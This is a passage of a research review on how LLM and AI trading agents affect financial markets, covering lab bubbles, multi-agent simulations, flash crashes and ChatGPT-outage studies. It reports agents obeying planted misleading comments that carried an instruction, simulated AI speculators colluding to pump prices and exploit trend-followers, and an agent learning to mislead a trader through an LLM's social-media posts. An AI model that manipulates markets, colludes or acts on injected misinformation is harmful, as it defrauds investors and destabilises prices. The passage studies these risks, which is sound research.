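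One GPT-3.5 bubble ended by accident when an agent wrote that it expected the price to keep rising but gave a forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one. That halted the rise, and the other agents gradually turned pessimistic. The AI agents' strategies also varied less than people's. In a market where high forecasts lower the price, as when farmers expect a good price and plant too much, the AI agents largely stopped following trends.

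In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models, with six copies of one model in each market. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's worth, for at least three rounds. Ten of the models never produced a bubble. The table covers the other five and the human groups. The last two columns describe the first bubble in each market.

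| Participants | Markets with a bubble | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to lose half the peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |

GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. Saxena and colleagues think bubbles need models of middling ability, because weak models do not project a trend forward aggressively enough and strong ones calculate that the asset is worth 60. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers turned off its reasoning mode, which supports the claim about weak models.

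The strong models were less reliable when they traded alongside other models. Saxena and colleagues ran a market 50 times with six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half the runs, some of them after 25 calm rounds.

In another experiment, a single strong model was placed among five copies of Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each began by forecasting 60, then abandoned that forecast and followed the trend. Gemini's explanations show it predicting what the other agents would predict. It earned an average of 536 per round, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Gemini made the bubbles shorter and sharper, while GPT-5 Mini's more cautious forecasts damped them.

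Participants in these markets only forecast, but in *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had agents buy and sell shares. Twenty copies of a model each started with 100 in cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds. Each round, a share paid an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earned 5 percent interest, so a share's fundamental value was 14 throughout. The agents could not borrow or sell shares they did not own.

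The models again differed widely. The price hardly left 14 with DeepSeek V3, but was typically more than 10 away from it with Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini. Newer versions could be much steadier, and Llama 3.3 70B priced the share almost exactly right. When Ouyang and Sui paired two models in one market, the mispricing was often between the levels each model produced alone, but some pairs did about as badly as the worse model.

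On average across the models, a 10 percent price rise in the latest round was associated with a forecast return about 6 percentage points higher over the following ten rounds. This average must come mostly from the markets with bubbles, because a price that stays at 14 has no trend to extrapolate. Like human investors, the agents tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it. In their written plans during bubbles, they often recognised that the share was overpriced and proposed selling it to someone else later. Bubbles were smaller when the agents were told to focus on the share's value and larger when they were told to ride the trend.

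### Why the experiments disagree

Hansen and Lee's agents ignored what other traders had done, while many agents in the bubble experiments chased the trend. Differences between the models used explain part of this contrast, but probably not all of it. Llama 3 70B followed its private signal almost perfectly in the herding experiment, yet its close successor, Llama 3.1 70B, produced one of the worst bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's markets.

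A likelier cause is what the agents were trying to achieve. In the herding experiment, each agent trades once and its profit depends on whether the asset turns out to be worth 0 or 100. It has nothing to gain from guessing what others think, except as evidence about the asset. The forecasting markets reward something else. Their price formula can be rewritten as

price = (20/21) × average forecast + (1/21) × 60

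so an accurate forecast is about 95 percent a matter of matching the other participants and 5 percent a matter of knowing the asset's worth. In Morris and Shin's model of public information, this corresponds to an r, the strength of the wish to match others, of roughly 0.95. In the herding experiment, r is zero. Once the price has reached 200, an agent that insists on 60 earns nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash did better by dropping its correct valuation.

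Investors who care about next month's price fall between these extremes. An agent that has to show good monthly returns has more reason to chase a trend than one that holds shares for their dividends, even if both run on the same model.

The instructions also differ. Hansen and Lee's prompt gives the signal's accuracy, which encourages the agents to calculate 0.7 × 100. The forecasting prompts give the agents little except a growing table of past prices. To separate the effect of the goal from that of the instructions, researchers would have to run the same models in one market and change only how they are paid.

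The bubble experiments also suggest that mixing model families does not always make a market safer, although in theory it should, because it lowers the correlation floor. A market of six Gemini 3 Flash agents was perfectly stable, but a market of six different models was not, because the steadier agents adapted to the trend-followers. Every model except Qwen3-32B behaved consistently in a market of its own copies, but consistency wasn't always good, since six copies of o3-mini produced a bubble every time.

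The evidence on falling prices is sparse. Apart from o3's, the AI bubbles in the table deflated more slowly than the human ones. But the forecasters held no positions, and Ouyang and Sui's traders could not borrow, so a falling price never forced any of them to sell.

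## Simulated markets with many AI agents

The laboratory markets had no automatic rules for cutting losses, and few had more than 30 traders. A simulation can include thousands of agents with such rules and replay decades of real prices. But the researcher has to invent both the market and the traders, and some results follow directly from those design choices.

### What the builder has to decide

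In each round of an agent-based simulation, every agent sees the state of the market and places an order. The program combines the orders, calculates a new price and updates each agent's cash and shares. The next round starts from these results.

The builder first needs a rule for price impact. Ross and colleagues use a straight line:

new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of agents

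where δ is small in a deep market and large in a thin one. Kohli uses the square-root rule. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, avoids a formula by having the agents post the standing offers themselves, so depth depends on their willingness to trade. LLMs answer too slowly for continuous trading, so orders in this market arrive in rounds.

Most builders add noise traders, which buy and sell at random. They represent people who trade for reasons unrelated to value, such as a household selling shares to buy a car. Builders also usually set a fair value, which nobody knows for a real share, so that the researcher can measure how wrong the price is.

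The builder must also decide who buys when the price falls. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulate an asset that is always worth $100. Their value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100. If someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price drops until the value traders are buying 200 shares a second. That happens at $2.50 below fair value, which is close to the simulated fall of about 2.6 percent. With half as many value traders, the fall would be about 5 percent.

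### Agents that share information

Ross and colleagues built two market simulations to test whether the similarity they had found among LLMs in their panel test is harmful. Each simulation has one asset and lasts 100 rounds. The asset's fair value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66. The LLM agents see the price and its recent history, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of fair value. They then choose to hold or to order a number of shares to buy or sell. The other traders are noise traders, and a market maker quotes buying and selling prices 0.5 percent apart.

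The researchers varied the LLM agents' share of the market from 0% to 100%. All LLM agents in a run used the same model. The researchers ran each setting of the first simulation with only five random seeds, the starting numbers for the computer's random draws.

In the first simulation, the average gap between price and fair value fell steadily as LLM agents replaced noise traders, whichever model the agents used. When LLM agents made up the whole market, the average gap was between 1.33 and 2.10. Noise traders know nothing about fair value, so on their own they leave the price near its starting point of 100, and a price that stayed there would be wrong by about 10 on average. The LLM agents did better than this low baseline because they had an estimate of fair value and traded on it.

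The models' errors differed because some traded more cautiously than others. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite traded about 1.5 shares for each dollar of mispricing and had the smallest error. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three on general tests, traded about 1.15 shares per dollar and had the largest. These errors are consistent with the mispricing shrinking by between a quarter and two fifths each round. If so, nearly all the error arises just after the two jumps.

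In the second simulation, every agent also read eight market comments each round. In the neutral version, the comments mixed good and bad news, and the price still followed fair value better than with noise traders alone. In the misleading version, all eight comments claimed that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. The pricing error then rose steeply with the LLM share, and at full LLM share it was five to seven times the error with noise traders alone.

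Ross and colleagues also measured directional accuracy, the share of orders that pushed the price towards fair value. Every model scored 100 percent with the neutral comments.

| Model | Average error, accurate signals | Directional accuracy, misleading comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (first simulation), Flash (second) | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 42% |

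Sonnet's orders pushed the price the wrong way more often than random orders would have. The experiment used only three random seeds per setting, so small differences between models mean little.

If every agent had believed the comments and the price had settled 25 to 30 percent below fair value, the average error would have been about 28, or roughly three times that of a price stuck at 100. The actual error was five to seven times that of a stuck price, which suggests that the agents kept selling after the price had already fallen by the amount the comments claimed. Ross and colleagues do not discuss this. Some agents may have taken the repeated comments as a fresh reason to sell each round, whatever the price.

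The test was also harsh. The comments were unanimous, lasted for all 100 rounds and included an instruction, so the agents may have been following the instruction more than believing the comments. There was no human comparison group, and people who heard eight voices contradict one uncertain estimate might also have gone along with them. Each run used one model family, so the simulation cannot show whether a mixed market would do better, though the choice of models would matter if Gemini really is harder to mislead than Sonnet.

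### Agents that share risk rules

Kohli simulates clients whose AI agents manage their savings. The agents follow formulas instead of running on LLMs. Kohli adjusted the formulas to match measurements of real models, and they take little compute, so the simulation can cover thousands of clients over many years.

The market contains 20 large US stocks. Kohli generates their underlying returns by stringing together blocks of about 20 days of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, which preserves the tendency of bad days to cluster. The agents' trades push prices away from this underlying path, and the effect fades by 5 percent a day.

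Every day, each agent forms a view of every stock, adjusts its client's portfolio slightly and checks the portfolio's risk. Half the agents have a volatility target, and 30 percent have a drawdown rule that halves risky holdings after a 15 percent loss. The chance that a client talks to their agent rises from about 10 percent on a quiet day to 55 percent after a market move three times the usual size.

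The correlation between two agents' views is

(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

where h is the part of the variation in views that comes from the individual client, c is the share of the rest that is common to all providers, and H is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of provider concentration. Kohli sets h at 0.4, takes c = 0.48 from the panel test of Ross and colleagues, and uses the consumer chatbot figure of 0.66 for H. The correlation is then 0.49, which gives about 2.0 effective decision-makers however many clients there are. At the concentration found in business spending the number is 2.7, and with a very large number of equal providers it is 3.5.

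Even a small group of agents can place orders that are large relative to daily trading. In Kohli's market, about 0.4 percent of all shares change hands each day. If agents manage 5 percent of the market and cut their holdings by a tenth, they sell 0.5 percent of all shares, which is more than a normal day's volume.

Kohli mainly measures danger by how far the agents' own trading pushes down the stock index over five days in the worst 1 percent of cases. This fall is 62 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) when agents manage 1 percent of the market, 141 when they manage 5 percent, and 216 when they manage 15 percent. The loss therefore grows roughly with the square root of the agents' market share, so quadrupling their share about doubles the loss.

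To see what the agents' speed adds, Kohli compared them with the traditional robo-adviser, which has the same views but reviews each client only about once a month. The AI agents caused tail losses 1.47 to 1.90 times as large. The estimates are imprecise, and at a 5 percent share the ratio is 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79. The two also differ in several ways at once, including how often the software checks risk, how quickly it trades and whether clients' attention matters. None of these differences requires a foundation model, so an ordinary rule-based program that checked everyone's risk daily and sold at once would presumably cause much of the same damage.

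Tail losses did not rise when more clients used the same provider, and if anything they fell slightly. Part of the reason is that an agent's view about one stock mostly leads it to sell that stock and buy another, which keeps the money in the market. Under the square-root rule, a shared preference for one stock can also reduce the average price fall. If the agents together sell 4 units of each of two stocks to reduce risk, each price falls by √4 = 2. If they also move 5 units from the second stock into the first, the first has net buying of 1 and rises by 1, while the second has net selling of 9 and falls by 3, so the average fall is 1. If impact were proportional to order size, the shared preference would not change the average.

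Kohli tested this explanation by repeating the simulation with proportional impact. Among agents with strong views, concentration had clearly reduced losses in the original simulation, but the reduction was smaller in the repeat and could be due to chance. Kohli's result is therefore weak evidence that concentration protects a market, but reasonable evidence that concentrated opinions about individual stocks need not cause a market-wide fall.

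Kohli also replayed seven periods of market stress, using the actual returns as the underlying path and adding agents that held 10 percent of the market.

| Episode | Largest fall without agents | Change with agents (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | +253 ± 61 |
| 2000–01 | 26.3% | +109 ± 75 |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −148 ± 26 |
| 2011 | 18.8% | +178 ± 37 |
| 2018 | 23.2% | +88 ± 149 |
| 2020 | 39.7% | +858 ± 112 |
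| 2022 | 17.8% | −15 ± 100 |

In 2020, the agents deepened the fall from about 40 to about 48 percent. In 2008, they made the low point shallower because they sold early and bought back as volatility eased, before the underlying prices reached their low. They still pushed prices as much as 6 percent below the underlying path. Fast crashes are more dangerous in this model because the agents have no time to buy back.

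The replay probably overstates the 2020 figure in one respect. Real prices in March 2020 already reflected selling by funds with volatility targets, and the simulation uses those prices as its baseline and adds more selling of the same kind.

The agents' selling is more a joint response to volatility in the underlying market than a cascade, because the price falls they cause themselves lead to little further selling. Even in a harsher version of Kohli's model, with proportional impact, risk rules for every agent and agents managing 20 percent of the market, the estimated feedback strength was only about 0.06, which enlarges an initial fall by about 6 percent. The model has no borrowed money, so it leaves out the mechanism that might make feedback strong.

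### Why the two simulations point to different dangers

Ross and colleagues find that the danger comes from shared misinformation, while Kohli finds that it comes from synchronised automatic selling. Most of the difference is due to how their markets are designed. Ross and colleagues' market has a single asset, so an agent that turns pessimistic can only sell out of the market, whereas Kohli's agents can move into other stocks. Kohli's agents can make only small departures from each client's normal portfolio, but their risk rules can halve the client's risky holdings, so automatic selling is bound to matter more than opinion. Ross and colleagues' agents have no risk rules.

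The two papers also use different measures. Average error over 100 rounds picks up a long period of mispricing, even if the price falls slowly. Kohli's measure picks up sudden falls over five days, but not a gradual decline over a year.

In one test, Kohli made agents too pessimistic for five days, misleading either every provider's agents or only one provider's. When all the agents were misled, the market fell by about 122 basis points under today's consumer market shares and by 128 with ten equal providers, so provider diversity did not help. When only one provider's agents were misled, the damage depended on that provider's size.

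| Agents using the misled provider | Largest fall (basis points) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 105 |
| 40% | 67 |
| 10% | 19 |

Concentration therefore matters when one company's model fails, but hardly at all when a false story reaches everyone, like the comments in Ross and colleagues' simulation.

Neither simulation puts LLM agents with risk rules into a market with several assets. In such a market, the two dangers could combine. A false story might start the selling, and the resulting volatility would trigger the risk rules of agents that had not believed the story.

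### Mixed populations

Lopez-Lira gave LLM agents different written roles, such as value investor, momentum trader or market maker, and let them trade. One agent, told to profit from market inefficiencies, calculated that a share paying $1.40 a year in dividends was worth $28 at a 5 percent interest rate. It offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50 when the price was $29.

The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. The same simulated market could produce a price close to fair value, a bubble or a slow reaction to news, depending on the mix of roles. Earlier tests found that rewording a prompt did little to vary a model's answers, but assigning a different strategy changes what the agent does. Conversely, if a popular app tells every customer's agent to follow trends by default, the agents may trade alike even if the app uses several models.

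*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates individual Chinese investors with agents whose profiles are based on 639 users of an investing website and their 11,965 transactions. One profile describes a man who quickly sells investments that have gained more than 10 percent and holds on to losing ones. The agents run on GPT-4o, read news and post on a simulated social network, which shows them posts from users who trade similarly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that markets of up to 1,000 of these agents reproduced the extreme moves and clustered volatility of real markets, and that optimism spread until it produced bubbles.

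By contrast, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Trading* that LLM traders did not reliably produce large bubbles when they knew the asset's fair value. The LLMs' strategies also varied less than people's. TwinMarket's agents had human biases written into their profiles and a social feed that grouped similar traders together, so their bubbles are better evidence about the people they imitate than about how AI agents would trade if asked only to make money.

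### Trend-followers and the agents that exploit them

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge and colleagues trained three types of agent: a cautious investor, a manipulator that earned a bonus for frequent trading, and a herd-follower that earned a bonus for following the recent trend. The agents learned from hourly prices of the cryptocurrencies AAVE, ETC and SUI. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of heavy losses, while manipulators had the fewest but longest. This is pilot evidence, based on inspecting charts from one training run per setting. The agents trained separately and their trades did not move prices, so the experiment cannot show whether herd-followers destabilise a market.

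In a follow-up, Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, let trades affect prices. The follow-up explains the short episodes: a herd-follower in this design sells half its full position whenever the price falls, so within two periods it has nothing left to lose. Its selling, however, prolongs the market's fall for everyone else. In the simplest version of the model,

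return = β × (direction of the last move) + news

where β is positive if trend-followers outweigh traders who bet against the last move. Suppose news has a standard deviation of 1 percent and β is also 1 percent. After a fall, the chance of another fall is 84 percent, and falls last 6.3 periods on average. If β is −1 percent, the chance is 16 percent and falls last only 1.2 periods. Both markets have exactly the same volatility, because half the returns scatter around +1 percent and half around −1 percent in each. Someone who watches only the size of price moves cannot tell them apart. Kohli found something similar, as adding agents with a 15 percent share raised annual index volatility only from 19.5 to 19.7 percent.

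Aldridge also asked what a profit-seeking trader would do alongside a herd. Joining is profitable because the herd's next orders push the price further in the same direction, while betting against the herd always loses money. Joining becomes more profitable as more traders do it, so learning agents end up either all joining or all staying out. This result depends on the model's price having no fair value to return to, which means that a trader who sells into an unjustified rise never profits from a correction. Traders who know roughly what an asset is worth, like the LLM agents in Ross and colleagues' first simulation, would have a reason to bet against the herd.

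In Aldridge's model, market makers who earn the gap between buying and selling prices trade against the herd. But once enough traders have joined the herd, the market makers all leave at once. They return only after the number of traders following the herd drops well below the level that drove them out.

Informed agents can also create the trend themselves. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes Wharton simulations, which Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, where AI speculators did this without communicating. When good news arrived, they bought enough to push the price above the asset's new value, then sold together at the expense of the trend-followers. In related simulations, the agents kept cooperating because they learned that pushing the price past a certain point would provoke aggressive trading by the others.

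Speculators find it difficult to coordinate in this way because each is tempted to sell before the others once a bubble is large, and because they have little means of punishing a defector if the bubble never grows. Dou (2026) reports in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that agents able to plan ahead overcame both problems, and that they settled on destabilising strategies when trend-following was strong.

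Goldstein argues that such results carry over to real markets because software, unlike people, behaves the same in an experiment as outside it. But agents in the simulation could learn what to expect from a fixed group of rivals, whereas competitors in real markets come and go and change their programs.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a different form of manipulation, in which a single learning agent controlled an LLM that posted on a simulated social network. The agent learned to mislead a trader that followed online sentiment and raised its own profit by about 50 percent. A trading agent might therefore learn to produce false comments like those Ross and colleagues wrote by hand.

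### Which results depend on chosen parameters

Some findings hold only for particular values the researcher picked. The table gives cases where another plausible choice changes the result. The figures for Ross and colleagues and for effective decision-makers follow from the formulas above, and the others come from the papers.

| Result | Chosen value | With a different value |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues: models that trade more boldly keep the price closer to fair value | Low δ (deep market) | With δ above about 0.75, bold models overshoot and the cautious Sonnet does best |
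| Kohli: 2.0 effective decision-makers | Individual clients account for 40% of the variation in views | At 80%, about 6 |
| Kohli: tail losses rise with the square root of adoption | Square-root price impact | With proportional impact and risk rules for every agent, losses rise from 308 to 1,052 basis points as the agents' share goes from 5% to 20% |
| Kohli: tail losses of roughly 200 basis points at a 5% share | Standard strength of price impact | 93 at half strength, 309 at one and a half times |

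Of these, the strength of price impact deserves the most attention, because it is the hardest to know before a crisis. Kohli tried a version in which buyers withdraw as turbulence rises, which can up to double each trade's price impact. Tail losses rose but stayed finite. When the impact could triple, one of the three simulated markets collapsed, with prices moving ever further from their underlying path. The finding that feedback is weak therefore holds only while buyers stay in the market.

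Random variation also matters. The tail loss is 141 basis points in one of Kohli's batches and 195 in another, though both appear to use the same standard setting. Each batch has only a few random seeds, and the difference between the two is larger than many of the effects the simulations are meant to detect.

Aldridge's example of falls lasting 6.3 periods requires trend-following to move prices as much as news does. In the hourly cryptocurrency data that Aldridge and colleagues used, one hour's return barely helped predict the next. If Aldridge's formula described those markets, a link that weak would make runs of falling hours last barely longer than the two hours expected by chance. The link was averaged over two years, however, which could hide short bursts of strong trend-following.

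The agents' share of the market is the least certain number. Kohli tested shares between 1 and 15 percent because no data exist on how much money such agents move. The largest digital advice platform that Kohli cites has $344.6 billion under advice, less than 1 percent of the value of US stocks. Only some of that money is likely to follow rules like the ones in the model. The 2020 replay assumes an agent share more than ten times the platform's.

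## What live stock and futures markets show

Records of real trading do not depend on a researcher's guess about price impact or the number of agents in the market, but outsiders can usually see only prices and orders, not who traded or why. Automated traders played a part in three well-known episodes, in 2007, 2010 and 2013. None involved foundation models, so they can show how automated selling spreads but not whether LLMs make similar decisions. Evidence on whether LLMs do so comes from recent studies of investors who use ChatGPT, funds that use AI, and contests between models.

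### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Some hedge funds pick shares by formula. They own the shares they expect to do well and bet against an equal value of shares they expect to do badly, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect them. On 7 and 8 August 2007 many of these funds lost heavily, although share and bond markets moved little. Their losses continued on 9 August, when the S&P 500 fell nearly 3 percent, and prices largely reversed the next day. Press reports the following week put the funds' losses for the month at 5 to 30 percent.

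Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type on about 3,700 US shares. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and bets against the previous day's winners. If the average share rose 1 percent yesterday, the strategy buys a share that fell 2 percent and bets the same amount against one that rose 4 percent, because both were 3 percentage points from the average. It makes money when yesterday's moves reverse and loses when someone keeps selling the same shares for days, so large losses suggest that a big portfolio is being sold off.

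| August 2007 | Simulated return |
|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% |

The three losses add up to 6.85 percent, about 7.6 times the strategy's normal variation over three days. Real funds borrowed to enlarge their positions, and with $8 of positions for each $1 of capital, the loss would have been about 27 percent. A fund that did nothing would have ended the week almost where it began, but one that cut its positions on Thursday would have kept the loss and missed the rebound.

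Khandani and Lo think that one large fund or trading desk had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on subprime mortgages elsewhere in the same firm. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that other funds had chosen with similar formulas. Those funds reached their loss limits, and their selling spread the losses further. The strategy had also become crowded. Its simulated average return had dropped from 1.38 percent a day in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, and funds had borrowed more to make up for it. During the hedge-fund crisis of August 1998, the same simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress.

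They call this explanation tentative because the evidence is indirect. Their 2008 follow-up, which used transaction data and simulated portfolios built on five valuation measures, also found evidence that funds had been unwinding such portfolios.

If Khandani and Lo are right, shared signals mattered long before the crisis, because they led the funds to own the same shares. One firm's need for cash was then enough to start the selling, even if no model's output had changed. A test of each fund's model on 6 August might have found nothing alarming, and anyone watching the main index would have seen nothing alarming on the first two days.

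### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). An institutional investor, worried by bad economic news from Europe, wanted to protect its share portfolio by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion.

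According to regulators quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the firm set an algorithm to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The buyers at first included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, the futures fell about 3 percent. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, so shares fell by about as much, according to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. High-frequency traders then began passing contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's software soon paused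 futures trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

The algorithm set its selling pace by trading volume, which was a misleading measure that afternoon of how much the market could absorb. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 9,000 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume doubles, the algorithm sells 18,000, even though no new buyers have appeared.

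The exchange and the seller both objected to blaming the order. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of volume while the order was being filled. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the seller, the fund manager Waddell & Reed, said that the futures had risen during its trade and that markets normally absorb orders of that size easily. But much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, so the order's share of volume understates its effect. That effect depended on net selling compared with the depth available to absorb it. In *Crash Cart*, the CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon, and concluded that there was "no one culprit".

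Many people blamed high-frequency trading for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared groups of traders using audit-trail data, which are detailed regulatory records of individual trades. They found that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash and had traded as they did on the three previous days, with high volume and small holdings. This does not mean they were harmless, because traders that never hold much cannot absorb a large order for long, even when they trade normally.

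The 2010 flash crash began with one seller's large order in a thin market, so it is better evidence of what follows such an order than of similar programs all starting to sell at once. High-frequency programs with similar limits on their holdings resold the contracts instead of keeping them, and arbitrage spread the fall from futures to shares within minutes. The crash also led to new rules for trading halts.

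### A false headline in April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell almost 1 percent within a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the news agency and the White House denied the story.

Commentators blamed programs that scan headlines and trade on them. Researchers cannot confirm this from prices alone, because people read the message too, and programs that only follow price trends could have sold without reading anything. To measure each group's contribution, researchers would need records like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for 2010.

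Of the three episodes, this one most resembles the common response that worries regulators, since one false public signal reached everyone at once. It did little lasting damage because an equally public denial followed within minutes. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, nobody corrected the false comments.

### Trading when ChatGPT is down

Few investors disclose whether they used AI for a trade, but OpenAI publishes the times when ChatGPT stops working. These outages usually have nothing to do with the stock market, so researchers can compare trading during them with trading at ordinary times.

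Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports a drop of about 6 percent on the New York Stock Exchange across eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies with fresh news and for those owned by institutions that trade often. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that volume fell only after about 30 minutes. This delay suggests that ChatGPT was helping people decide on trades and not placing orders itself.

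*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) uses 21 ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024, averaging 101 minutes, to test directly whether the chatbot makes small investors trade alike. It covers 2,340 US stocks in five-minute intervals and compares each interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. It identifies small investors' trades by the fractions of a cent that brokers typically add to their prices.

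| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Small investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of small investors' trades | −6.3% |
| One-sidedness of their orders | No significant change |
| Price impact | −15% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Shares also moved together less during ChatGPT outages. Within an industry, the strongest common pattern explained 14.1 percent of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 20.8 percent at ordinary times. He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer" that turns scattered individual mistakes into a market-wide risk.

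The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. One-sidedness, the size of the gap between small investors' buying and selling, is the most direct sign of trading together, and it did not change during the outages. Net buying swung more from one interval to the next, which He takes as a sign that ChatGPT normally coordinates people. But part of that increase would occur anyway, because random differences between buyers and sellers cancel out less when there are fewer trades. With 6.3 percent fewer independent trades, the balance between buying and selling would vary about 3 percent more.

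He also reports that disagreement among investors rose during outages, but he measures disagreement by how much a stock trades compared with the market or with its own past, and trading can rise for many other reasons.

The 27.5 percent drop in market-wide volatility is very large for a 6 percent drop in small investors' trades. All stocks share the same market movement, so 21 outages provide only 21 observations of it, however many stocks the data contain. A few turbulent comparison days could therefore change the estimate a lot. For the outage of 20 March 2023, which makes up nearly a tenth of the total outage time, the comparison days fell in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when the whole market was unusually volatile.

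In both outage studies, prices are calmer and price impact is lower when ChatGPT is down, but the explanations differ. Cheng, Lin and Zhao think that fewer well-informed investors are trading. They also find that AI-assisted trading makes prices reflect companies' prospects better in the long run. In the other study, He thinks that ChatGPT normally adds to overreaction. If small investors' selling was a mistake, prices should bounce back afterwards. At ordinary times prices do bounce back within three to five days, and the bounce is weaker during outages. However, most of the outage estimates are only marginally significant, and the pattern does not appear for purchases.

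Both explanations could be right at different levels of use. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI adds both information and correlated errors to trading, so the benefits rise and then fall as more people use it. In the data, efficiency gains peaked about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch. However, the correlated errors are part of the model, and other market changes could have produced the same peak.

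### Whether users follow the same advice

The outage study had no data on what users asked, what ChatGPT answered or which accounts then traded, so its results do not measure correlation between users. Other studies come closer to measuring this correlation by comparing trades or prices with the answers an AI model gives.

Soon after ChatGPT's release, small investors' trades began to align with its reading of the news, and the alignment disappeared during ChatGPT outages, according to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025). Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, were already trading in line with such readings before ChatGPT existed, presumably using earlier software.

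Even weak alignment with one source can matter when there are many users. If each user's trades had a correlation of 0.2 with the AI's reading and nothing else in common, any two users' trades would have a correlation of 0.04. However many users there were, they would then be equivalent to at most 25 independent decision-makers.

*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines records of users' questions and the AI's answers. A stock's return tended to be higher on days when the answers about it were more positive. That does not show that the answers moved the price. A co-author, quoted by CUHK Business School, thinks the AI mostly repeats the mood already in the market, though people who trust its answers may then push the price further.

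Users of different chatbots may get conflicting advice. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave US company headlines from 2023 and 2024 to models from six providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, OpenAI's and Google's models expected the share price to fall the next day. The other four expected a rise, including Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on an OpenAI model. Across the sample, the standard deviation of the six models' ratings was between 12 and 39 percent of the average rating, depending on the measure and the time horizon.

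A one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement between providers' models was also associated with 4.6 percent more abnormal trading volume the next day, but with little change in the balance between small investors' buying and selling. This is consistent with some users buying on one model's advice while others sold on another's. Ambiguous news could also have divided human investors without AI, but the outage evidence suggests the models contributed, since their disagreement was a 67 percent weaker predictor of returns while ChatGPT was down.

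The protection this offers depends on how users are spread across providers. Cheng, Hu and Li cite 2025 US figures in which ChatGPT had 59.7 percent of users and Copilot another 14.4 percent. The measure of disagreement weights the six models' ratings equally, but the advice that reaches investors comes mostly from OpenAI's models.

### Funds that use AI

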